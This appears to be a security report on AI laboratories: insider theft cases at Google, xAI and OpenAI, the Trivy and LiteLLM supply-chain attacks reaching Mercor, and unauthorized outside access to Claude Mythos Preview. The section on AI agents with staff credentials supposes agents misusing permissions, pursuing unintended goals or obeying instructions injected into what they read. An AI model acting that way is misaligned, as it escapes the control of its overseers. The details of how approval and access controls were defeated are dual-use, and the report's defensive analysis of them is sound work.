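By late 2023 he was running his own AI company in Beijing, and in November he presented it to investors there. The Wire China reports that Google's security staff received a tip about this on 29 December, checked his laptop's activity logs and found hundreds of uploads. He had started uploading 19 months earlier, and the logs had contained the evidence throughout.

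In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit a foreign government, as the charge requires (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

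### xAI: a resignation after a share sale

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025. In its *Complaint* (2025) it accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a Californian law on computer access, and fraud. Li was one of the company's earliest engineers. xAI alleges that he took confidential material about its chatbot Grok and meant to bring the company's "entire code base" to a new job at OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Breaks Ground in Trade Secrets Suit* (2025).

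xAI says Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares, and that it discovered the copying about two weeks after he left, during a routine review of its security logs. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegation that when it confronted Li, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it. Li had not yet answered the allegations in court by mid-September 2025.

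xAI separately sued OpenAI, which it accused of recruiting its staff to get at its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she held, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Her ruling left open whether Li took anything. It does suggest that a laboratory will struggle to hold a rival responsible for what a new employee brings along.

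### OpenAI: a recorder behind a television

Alfozan joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that on about 28 September 2026 he plugged an audio recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found the recorder two days later, hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Alfozan had no permission to enter the room, which executives used to discuss unreleased research and strategy and to brief government officials.

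OpenAI used its own AI models to study the device and identify who had planted it. Prosecutors say a hidden camera recorded Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found a similar recorder next to his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

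The former OpenAI worker accused of bugging a conference room faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors have not said why he might have wanted the recordings. They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI venture, and that he was days from flying to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. His lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend his paternity leave there. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) gives both accounts.

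Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail, partly because he might flee, but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors objected that their investigation was ongoing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that his trial should start in January 2027.

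### No known theft of weights by staff

Nobody has publicly accused an AI laboratory's employee of stealing a frontier model's weights. The closest case came in 2024, when an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an older model that Mistral had given the customer.

This is mildly reassuring, but the public record would probably look much the same if a theft had happened and the laboratory had kept quiet or never noticed. Google missed Ding's uploads for well over a year and learned of them because he had been seeking investors in public, which someone copying weights for an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

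Documents are much easier to carry out than model weights. At three kilobytes of plain text a page, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes. A 1-megabit-per-second connection would take 93 days to transfer a trillion-parameter model, but only 48 seconds to transfer those pages. Egress limits therefore would not stop a theft like Ding's, and a laboratory has to rely on controls over people.

### Vetting

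Vetting means checking people's backgrounds before hiring them and, in stricter schemes, periodically afterwards. A check at hiring would probably have missed all three men. Google hired Ding three years before his first upload. Alfozan had studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked in Bay Area technology for a decade, and been a permanent resident since 2020.

Later checks would have had a better chance of catching Ding, because he had taken on outside work. About three weeks after he began uploading, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later spent five months in China, where he met investors on its behalf. Requiring employees to declare outside work each year, and checking their declarations against company records and start-up events, might have revealed this long before the tip did.

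Based on xAI's allegations, such a search would have found nothing on Li. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors emphasize private WhatsApp messages, which an employer has no legitimate reason to read. Job offers from abroad are in any case ordinary for AI engineers.

Deeper background checks into debts or foreign contacts are intrusive and slow, so they make most sense for the few dozen people who can copy the model weights. They matter more at Anthropic because it does not promise to stop sophisticated insiders.

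### Need-to-know groups

A laboratory can also divide its staff by project, so that engineers learn about a new model only if they are working on it. OpenAI began doing this before the recorder case. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had introduced "information tents", under which staff on a sensitive project could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to the project. OpenAI had also put some technology on offline computers, fitted fingerprint readers to certain rooms, and blocked outside internet connections unless somebody approved them. It sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected that this model had been trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

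Tents of this kind would have reduced what Ding could take, because he wrote software but left with detailed documents on chips and network cards. They would have done less to protect the documents he needed for his work. For Li, the effect depends on how much of xAI's code he needed, and an early engineer at a young company can usually justify access to most of it.

Alfozan was not in the group that met in the conference room. If the allegations are true, he used the recorder to hear what need-to-know rules had kept from him. A door that opened only for invitees would have stopped him, provided nobody held it open. Prosecutors also allege that he used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Hiding the executives' calendars from other staff takes almost no effort and would have made it harder for him to choose a room.

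*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a similar lesson and called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Those controls also have to cover access to buildings.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive job so that nobody can do all of it alone. One example is two-party approval for access to weights. Another is having one team grant permissions and a different team review how people use them.

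Requiring a second person's approval would not have directly caught any of the three men. Ding and, allegedly, Li copied material they could open for their work, and no laboratory can require a second signature every time an engineer opens a document. Google could have required approval for bulk exports, but Ding copied material piecemeal, which might not have counted as a bulk export. An approval rule also would not stop someone from placing a recorder behind a television.

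Logging does help investigators after a theft. xAI says Li tried to cover his tracks. If logs go straight to a system that engineers cannot alter, a record remains even if a thief deletes the copies on a laptop.

The badge scans at Google illustrate the risk of relying on a second person's approval. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge on three days in one week. Whether or not the colleague knew why, people do favours for those they work with, and they may treat a request to approve an export as another favour.

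### Monitoring of unusual copying

Monitoring software can scan outgoing data for known confidential files, or it can compare what people copy with what they and their colleagues normally copy. Google's software seems to have relied too much on recognising files, which is why changing the format helped Ding. Comparing behaviour would have had a good chance of catching him, since hundreds of uploads from a work laptop to a personal account over a year are unusual in any format.

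Someone still has to investigate after an alert. If Google had searched Ding's older logs when it questioned him about the December upload, it would have found his earlier uploads about three weeks before the tip.

xAI says its monitoring detected Li's copying only after he had left with the material. That gave xAI grounds for a lawsuit and perhaps a chance to limit how far the material spread. Network monitoring would have missed Alfozan if, as prosecutors allege, he recorded speech on his own device. The equivalent control for recording devices is physically searching meeting rooms, and OpenAI's staff found the recorder within days.

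The main drawback of monitoring software is false alarms. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees and its software flags 1 per cent of them each week, which would be a good rate for such a tool. Investigators would get 50 names a week, or 2,600 a year, and perhaps one would be a thief. To find that one, they would have to read about the private habits of many innocent people, or else stop reading carefully. Raising the threshold reduces the number of names, but it also makes it easier for a patient thief to avoid being flagged.

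### Departures

When an employee leaves, a laboratory should close their accounts, cancel their API keys and take back their equipment the same day. This stops former staff from regaining access with a forgotten login, and it matters more under restricted release because one working account can be enough to use the model.

Closing employees' accounts when they resign would not have stopped Ding or Li. Ding moved the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, but he moved them from a personal account that Google did not control and could not close. Li allegedly made his copies before he quit. Alfozan had not resigned when OpenAI found the recorder.

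Reviewing the previous few months of logs on the day an employee gives notice would have worked better. In Ding's case, the review would have had to go back further, to the spring of 2023. In Li's case, it could have found the alleged copying about two weeks sooner. This takes a few hours for each departure, far less time than watching everyone equally closely all year.

Share sales and vesting dates (when staff gain full ownership of their shares) also give some warning. Li resigned three days after selling his shares. Prosecutors say Alfozan told his Saudi contact that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. A laboratory knows these dates in advance and could check logs around them, though nearly all employees who sell shares are not planning a theft.

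### Ways to report a concern

Ding's case is the best argument for making it easy to report a worry about a colleague, because a tip alerted Google when guards, badges and software had not. The person who scanned his badge might have been able to warn Google earlier. OpenAI learned of the recorder because its staff came across it. There is no public sign that anyone raised concerns about Li before he left.

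Staff also need a way to report the laboratory itself. If an employee thinks a model is unsafe or poorly secured and nobody inside will listen, they may take documents to a journalist, a rival or a recruiter with a sympathetic story. A reporting channel that bypasses the managers involved and leads to the board or an outside body gives that employee an alternative. As far as anyone knows, such a channel would have been irrelevant to all three engineers, since none of the allegations involves a grievance about safety.

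### What the controls cost

Secrecy leads researchers to duplicate work and miss mistakes that a colleague in another group would have spotted. Nobody has published a good measure of how much research is lost this way, so laboratories are mostly guessing. The harm from theft is also hard to measure. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

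Even an inept thief got out with thousands of pages, and a competent one who took the weights of a restricted model could do lasting damage. This is a reason to limit the burdensome controls to the weights and the few projects behind them, and to leave most researchers free to talk.

Suspicion of foreign-born staff is a more serious drawback, because American laboratories recruit heavily abroad. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding with espionage had another country been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). After Alfozan's arrest, the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI both spoke of national security, although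 the only charge concerned a recorder.

Nationality would have been a poor guide in these cases. Google and OpenAI each employed many people from abroad who took nothing, and the useful evidence was about conduct: uploads to a personal account, an undeclared company, and a man near a room he had no reason to visit. Prosecutors can point out that Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme and offered to help the country build computing power, and that a Saudi consulate offered to pay all of Alfozan's bail. Foreign governments do recruit engineers, and a laboratory that ignored this would be negligent. But rules about conduct can apply to everyone, and they would also catch an American selling secrets to another American.

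Both disputes arose in the case of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said he had earlier sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and that the personnel department had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

Security rules can put pressure on whistleblowers because an employee who gathers documents for a regulator looks much like one who gathers them for a competitor in the logs. Employers can also misuse the rules. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer alleged that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok.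 Konduparty (2026) mentions this claim alongside the dismissal of xAI's suit.

A laboratory can reduce the conflict by writing exit agreements that cover specific secrets and leave people free to criticise. It can also have someone outside the employee's chain of command decide whether suspicious copying was theft or part of a complaint. This takes time and lets some people keep documents the company would rather have back, but it seems worthwhile because frightened staff are less likely to pass on tips like the one that exposed Ding.

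### AI agents with staff credentials

Laboratories also give accounts to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out long tasks by itself. An agent that writes code or runs experiments may have much the same permissions as an engineer. It can misuse them if it misunderstands its instructions, pursues a goal its developers did not intend, or follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in something it reads. Of the controls above, vetting is replaced by testing before use, but even a well-tested agent may behave differently at work. Departure procedures are easy to forget because there is no resignation to trigger them, and an agent's keys may keep working long after its task ends. Monitoring is in some ways simpler because every action can be logged, but a thousand agents produce more log entries than people can read. An agent should have its own account, so that investigators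 can tell its actions from an engineer's, and its keys should expire when the task ends. It also should not be able to approve another agent's request for access to weights, because copies of the same model may make the same mistake.

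## The poisoned software package that reached a laboratory supplier (March 2026)

Programs often hold the same keys and passwords as the staff who run them, so a thief can tamper with software instead of recruiting an employee. In March 2026 attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models from many providers. Mercor was one of the companies that ran the altered library. It hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI laboratories, and its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

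The attackers got into LiteLLM through a security tool called Trivy. Researchers link the attacks on both tools to a group known as TeamPCP. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Australian police have since charged two alleged members.

### Trivy: a stolen token and an incomplete clean-up

Trivy, which the company Aqua Security maintains, scans software for known security flaws. Developers usually run it in a build pipeline, a series of programs that tests, assembles and publishes new code. The scanner may therefore run on the machine that holds the passwords for publishing the software.

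According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's pipeline in late February and took a privileged access token, which works much like an API key. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. The replacement took a few days, and Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) points out that attackers with a still-valid token could have stolen the new secrets during that time. Cancelling every credential at once would have shut them out, but a gradual changeover is tempting because it avoids halting every automated job that uses the old credentials until someone supplies new ones.

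On 19 March the attackers used the access they had kept to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and to alter trivy-action, a component that runs the scanner on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers choose a version of trivy-action by its tag, a label that anyone with enough access to the project can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code. Pipelines that used those tags then fetched the malicious code, even though their owners had changed nothing. The code stole secrets before running the real scan, so developers saw the results they expected.

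Aqua contained the attack about three hours after it began, but the attackers got back in on 22 March and published two more malicious versions. According to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026), other victims included the European Commission, and a group called ShinyHunters stole about 340 gigabytes from its cloud systems.

### LiteLLM: publishing passwords within reach of the scanner

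LiteLLM's developers used the scanner Trivy to check their code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three mistakes that let the altered scanner do so much damage. The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to run. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included permanent passwords for publishing LiteLLM, which Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers took.

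On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers download Python packages. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who read it there would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected part of the library. The programmer Willison (2026) explained the same day that installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the code in that version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the targets as cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and any secrets stored in a program's settings, where developers commonly keep API keys. The code sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

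### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM dates the first upload to 10:39 UTC on 24 March and says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, a figure many news reports repeated. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), however, 1 hour 19 minutes passed before the first report of malware, and 2 hours 32 minutes before staff quarantined the package.

PyPI's and LiteLLM's accounts conflict on when PyPI quarantined the packages. If the upload happened at 10:39, PyPI's account puts the first report at about 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. LiteLLM's account puts the quarantine at about 11:19, some 40 minutes before that first report. PyPI's figure is more credible because its own staff received the reports and imposed the quarantine.

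The download counts differ because they cover different periods. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who found 46,996 downloads in a period of only 46 minutes. Neither figure is a count of victims, since automated systems may download the same package many times.

Some accounts also give the wrong day for the uploads. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and a lawsuit against Mercor both date them to 27 March, but Willison was already writing about them on 24 March. LiteLLM revised its public notice on the 27th, which may explain the error.

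The exact window matters to a company deciding whether to replace its keys, because a check limited to installations in the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor first said only that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that it had contained the incident. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a 25 June letter to its contractors, says that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data, including personal information. The letter describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", but that description fits Trivy.

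teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor said in a notice on its website that the breach had exposed sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Mercor also said the effect on customers' data was limited because many customers work on their own platforms, and that it had given each customer the findings relevant to that customer.

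The extortion group Lapsus$, which had broken into Okta in 2022, claimed far more. It first claimed hundreds of gigabytes, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. By 2 April the claim had grown to as much as 4 terabytes, according to Nolan's (2026) *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks the total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

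Mercor had not validated the total by 6 April, when TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) appeared, and Mercor's June letter gives no figure. Judging by the samples, Lapsus$ probably had some real data, but the samples do not establish how much. The total is also a poor guide to what the laboratories lost, because nearly three-quarters of the claimed data was recordings and identity documents, while a description of a training method might fill a few pages.

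### How the laboratories responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and later ended it. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. The company said the incident did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Anthropic had made no public comment by early April.

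OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still Mercor's customers in July, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Mercor was also in early talks with investors at twice its October 2025 valuation. Losing Meta hurt Mercor, but other suppliers would not conclude from its finances that a breach is ruinous. A laboratory that wants better security from its suppliers probably has to demand it in contracts.

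### Why it mattered for restricted models

Nobody has reported that the intruders took model weights from Mercor or used a laboratory's model through Mercor's systems. The attack still put restricted models at risk because it exposed credentials and knowledge.

LiteLLM can serve as the gateway in the earlier bank example, and malicious code in it can read every key it holds. If one of those keys opens a restricted model, the thief's requests will appear to come from an approved partner. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the March releases might have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations.

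When attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, they were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models each account could use. Martin reports that the security company Wiz said this matched a known crime in which thieves run AI services and leave the account's owner with the bill. A thief who only wanted free computing could come across a restricted model this way.

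Mercor supplied competing laboratories, so its breach put information about several of them at risk. The Next Web lists details of how they select data, label it and plan training. A supplier's files can also show what a laboratory calls its unreleased models and how it arranges its systems. Outsiders reportedly used information from the Mercor breach to help find Claude Mythos Preview the following month. A laboratory can cancel a stolen key in minutes, but it needs longer to change its naming habits and cannot make a training method secret again once a rival has learned it.

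### Fixed versions with checksums

Developers can "pin" a package by telling the installer to fetch one particular version instead of the newest. The safest method adds a checksum, a short code computed from the contents of a file. If anyone alters the file, its checksum changes and the installer rejects it. A version number alone is weaker because someone can change the code behind it. The attackers did this to Trivy, keeping the old numbers on its tags, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered releases.

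Pinning software to specific versions could have stopped the attack from spreading at two points. LiteLLM's pipeline would have kept running an older, clean copy of Trivy, and LiteLLM's users would have kept the version they had. Pinning did protect customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, because its developers had pinned the versions of everything inside it.

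Many other users had no such protection. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them would have accepted the malicious releases. A company might therefore have installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because another package depended on it. To avoid picking up a new release this way, developers need a lock file, which records the version and checksum of every package in a program, including the indirect ones.

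Pinning is easy to set up but needs regular work, because someone has to review and install updates. If nobody does, the program keeps running old packages with publicly known flaws. Pinning also doesn't protect a developer who updates the lock file while a malicious version is available.

### Isolated build systems and short-lived credentials

In an isolated pipeline, each step runs in its own environment and receives only the secrets it needs. LiteLLM's scanner did not need the publishing passwords, so isolation would have given the altered Trivy access to little of use. Aqua's commercial products escaped the attack on Trivy partly because the company builds them on separate systems that share no secrets with the free project.

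Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later. PyPI's Trusted Publishing system gives a project's pipeline a short-lived token for a single release. The passwords stolen from LiteLLM were not limited to one release or a short period.

LiteLLM adopted both measures after the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes a new pipeline that runs tests and scans in isolated environments and publishes from a separate code repository. The main drawback is the engineering time, since the team has more systems to maintain and each release has to pass through all of them. Expiring tokens take little effort once set up, but PyPI supports them only for certain build services.

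### Signed build records

A signed build record, which PyPI calls an attestation, links a package to the source code and build system that produced it. Its cryptographic signature lets users check that nobody has forged the record.

In March the attackers uploaded their files without going through LiteLLM's pipeline, so they could not have supplied a valid record. But a missing record is suspicious only if the project normally provides one, and LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after the attack. To protect users, installers would also have to check for records and reject packages that lack one, which would block many harmless packages from projects that have never signed anything.

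### The second LiteLLM attack (October 2026)

By October LiteLLM had isolated its build steps, switched to expiring publishing tokens and begun signing releases. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October, this time without stealing a publishing password. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the package.

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public code repository. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) recounts that the team soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The tool held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and the attacker used it to obtain two engineers' tokens as well.

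LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule that week to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker pointed the release pipeline at malicious code, then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

This is a warning about two-party approval, which Anthropic also uses to protect model weights. An attacker with two stolen accounts can give both approvals. Approval from the device in the office would have been harder to fake, though Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove that requirement.

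Cancelling the exposed key in May would have stopped this attack with almost no effort. Least privilege would have limited the damage, because an experimental tool that proposed code changes did not need an owner's token. A signed build record would not have helped LiteLLM's users, because the signature was genuine.

### Inventories of components

A software bill of materials is an inventory of every package in a company's programs, including those that other packages bring in. With it, a company can find out within minutes of a warning whether it is affected and which machines' keys it must replace, though the inventory does not keep malicious code out.

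Without an inventory, staff have to search for the package. LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that searched old build logs for the two malicious versions. Searching takes time, and the intruder had access to Mercor until 30 March, six days after the public warnings. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly but does not say when, so it is unclear whether an inventory would have helped. Companies need to generate inventories automatically with each build, because one compiled by hand soon goes out of date.

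### Waiting before installing new versions

A company can also set its installers to ignore any version published in the last few days, which programmers call a dependency cooldown. Most attacks of this kind last only hours, because outside researchers and users notice the malware and the package index removes it.

| Malicious release in 2026 | Time available |
|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
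| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count |
| telnyx, another package attacked after the Trivy breach | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | About 1 hour 45 minutes on PyPI |

A seven-day wait before installing new releases would probably have protected Mercor, which says the intruder's access began on March 24, the day the malicious LiteLLM releases were uploaded. On that day, its installers would have accepted only versions published by March 17. The malicious releases would not have become eligible for installation until March 31, more than six days after PyPI withdrew them.

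A one-day delay would have been enough for every release in the table. The other six days allow for malware that takes longer to find, but even a seven-day delay would have been too short for the malicious JavaScript dependency of 2018, which went unnoticed for nearly two months.

The wait also works only if the attacker can't fake a version's age. In the Trivy attack, the altered code carried dates copied from the original releases, some of them years old. A package index avoids this problem by recording the upload time itself. In July 2026 PyPI also stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, so that attackers could not add malware to a version users already trusted.

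A cooldown, which delays the installation of new releases, takes almost no effort to set up. According to Willison, most of the main package installers added the option between September 2025 and April 2026. In September 2026, after attackers had used fake video calls to target maintainers of Rust packages, he called cooldowns probably the best defence available.

PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users about the malicious LiteLLM releases. One objection to waiting is that if everyone waited a week, fewer people would run new code and notice that it misbehaves. But researchers also scan new packages without relying on them, and reports from people PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx. If waiting became universal, the indexes would need to support more of this scanning.

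A bigger problem is that a strict seven-day wait would delay urgent security fixes, giving attackers a week to exploit each flaw. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, which puts users who have not installed it in more danger than before. For this reason, LiteLLM (2026) shares its most severe fixes privately first, so that customers can install them before the details become public.

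If a company's software needed ten urgent fixes a year, a strict wait would leave it exposed for up to 70 days a year to flaws whose fixes were already public. The two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 lasted a little over four hours in total. But the risks can't be compared by time alone, because an attacker still has to find a company with an unfixed flaw and break in, whereas the malicious LiteLLM packages stole secrets automatically from the machines that ran them.

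PyPI therefore recommends combining a wait with a system that looks for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used dependency-update tools, already exempt security updates from the wait by default. If a company had someone to review and install each of the ten fixes within a day, its exposure would fall from 70 days to 10. An attacker may try to pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the reviewer should confirm that an independent security advisory describes the flaw instead of relying on the package's own release notes.

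For a company that holds keys to a restricted model, a seven-day wait with reviewed exceptions seems a sensible default, because most updates are not urgent. After the attack, LiteLLM released its next clean version on 30 March, and a company with a strict wait could not have installed it until 6 April. The company would have lost little, because it would still have been running version 1.82.6, which was clean.

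## How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026)

On 26 March 2026, two days after attackers uploaded the first malicious LiteLLM packages, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible online. One was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. By one account, people without Anthropic's approval were using the model less than two weeks later.

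### Files that were public by default (March 2026)

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, traces the lapse to an outside supplier's software, which Anthropic used to publish its website. The software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. The drafts did not appear on the site, but anyone who knew how to request them could get them without logging in.

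After Fortune alerted Anthropic, the company closed the store and blamed "human error in the CMS [content management system] configuration". It said the files were early drafts unrelated to its core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture. Many were discarded images and logos.

The draft announcement was more useful to an outsider. Nolan reports that it named the model and gave the name Capybara to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. It said that training was complete and that a small group of early customers would get the model first. It also called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anyone who collected news of unreleased models now knew which model to look for and why it was valuable.

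A setting that keeps files private until someone publishes them would have prevented this. Its drawbacks are a click per file and the occasional missing picture on a web page. Nolan notes that AI coding tools make the lack of such a setting more dangerous, because they can search a large store of files and find patterns in file names that a person might miss.

### The launch of 7 April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations had access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

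Participants could reach Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president at Google Cloud, described Google's version as a private preview for a select group of customers. Anthropic and the three cloud companies each have their own system of accounts and permissions, so the rules on who could use the model had to match across four systems.

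Both public accounts of the leak involve contractors who worked for Anthropic's vendors, not Glasswing partners. Wide access among the partners was still a reasonable concern. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He said a leak "was bound to happen" and became more likely with each organisation that joined.

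### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, relied on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen. It reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group proved this with screenshots and a live demonstration.

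Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the central part of the story. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased models, using bots to search sites such as GitHub for details AI companies have left public. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, with permission to use some models and software for it. Bloomberg did not name the company that provided this work. The group then made "an educated guess about the model's online location", based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said the Mercor breach had revealed such details.

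The group reportedly wanted to play with new models without doing damage. It gave Mythos Preview tasks such as building simple websites and avoided cybersecurity questions, hoping Anthropic would not notice. The source said the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

Bloomberg's wording suggests that the source was the contractor. The demonstration makes the claim of access credible, but the person who said the use was harmless had an obvious interest in saying so.

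Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

### What Anthropic reported in August

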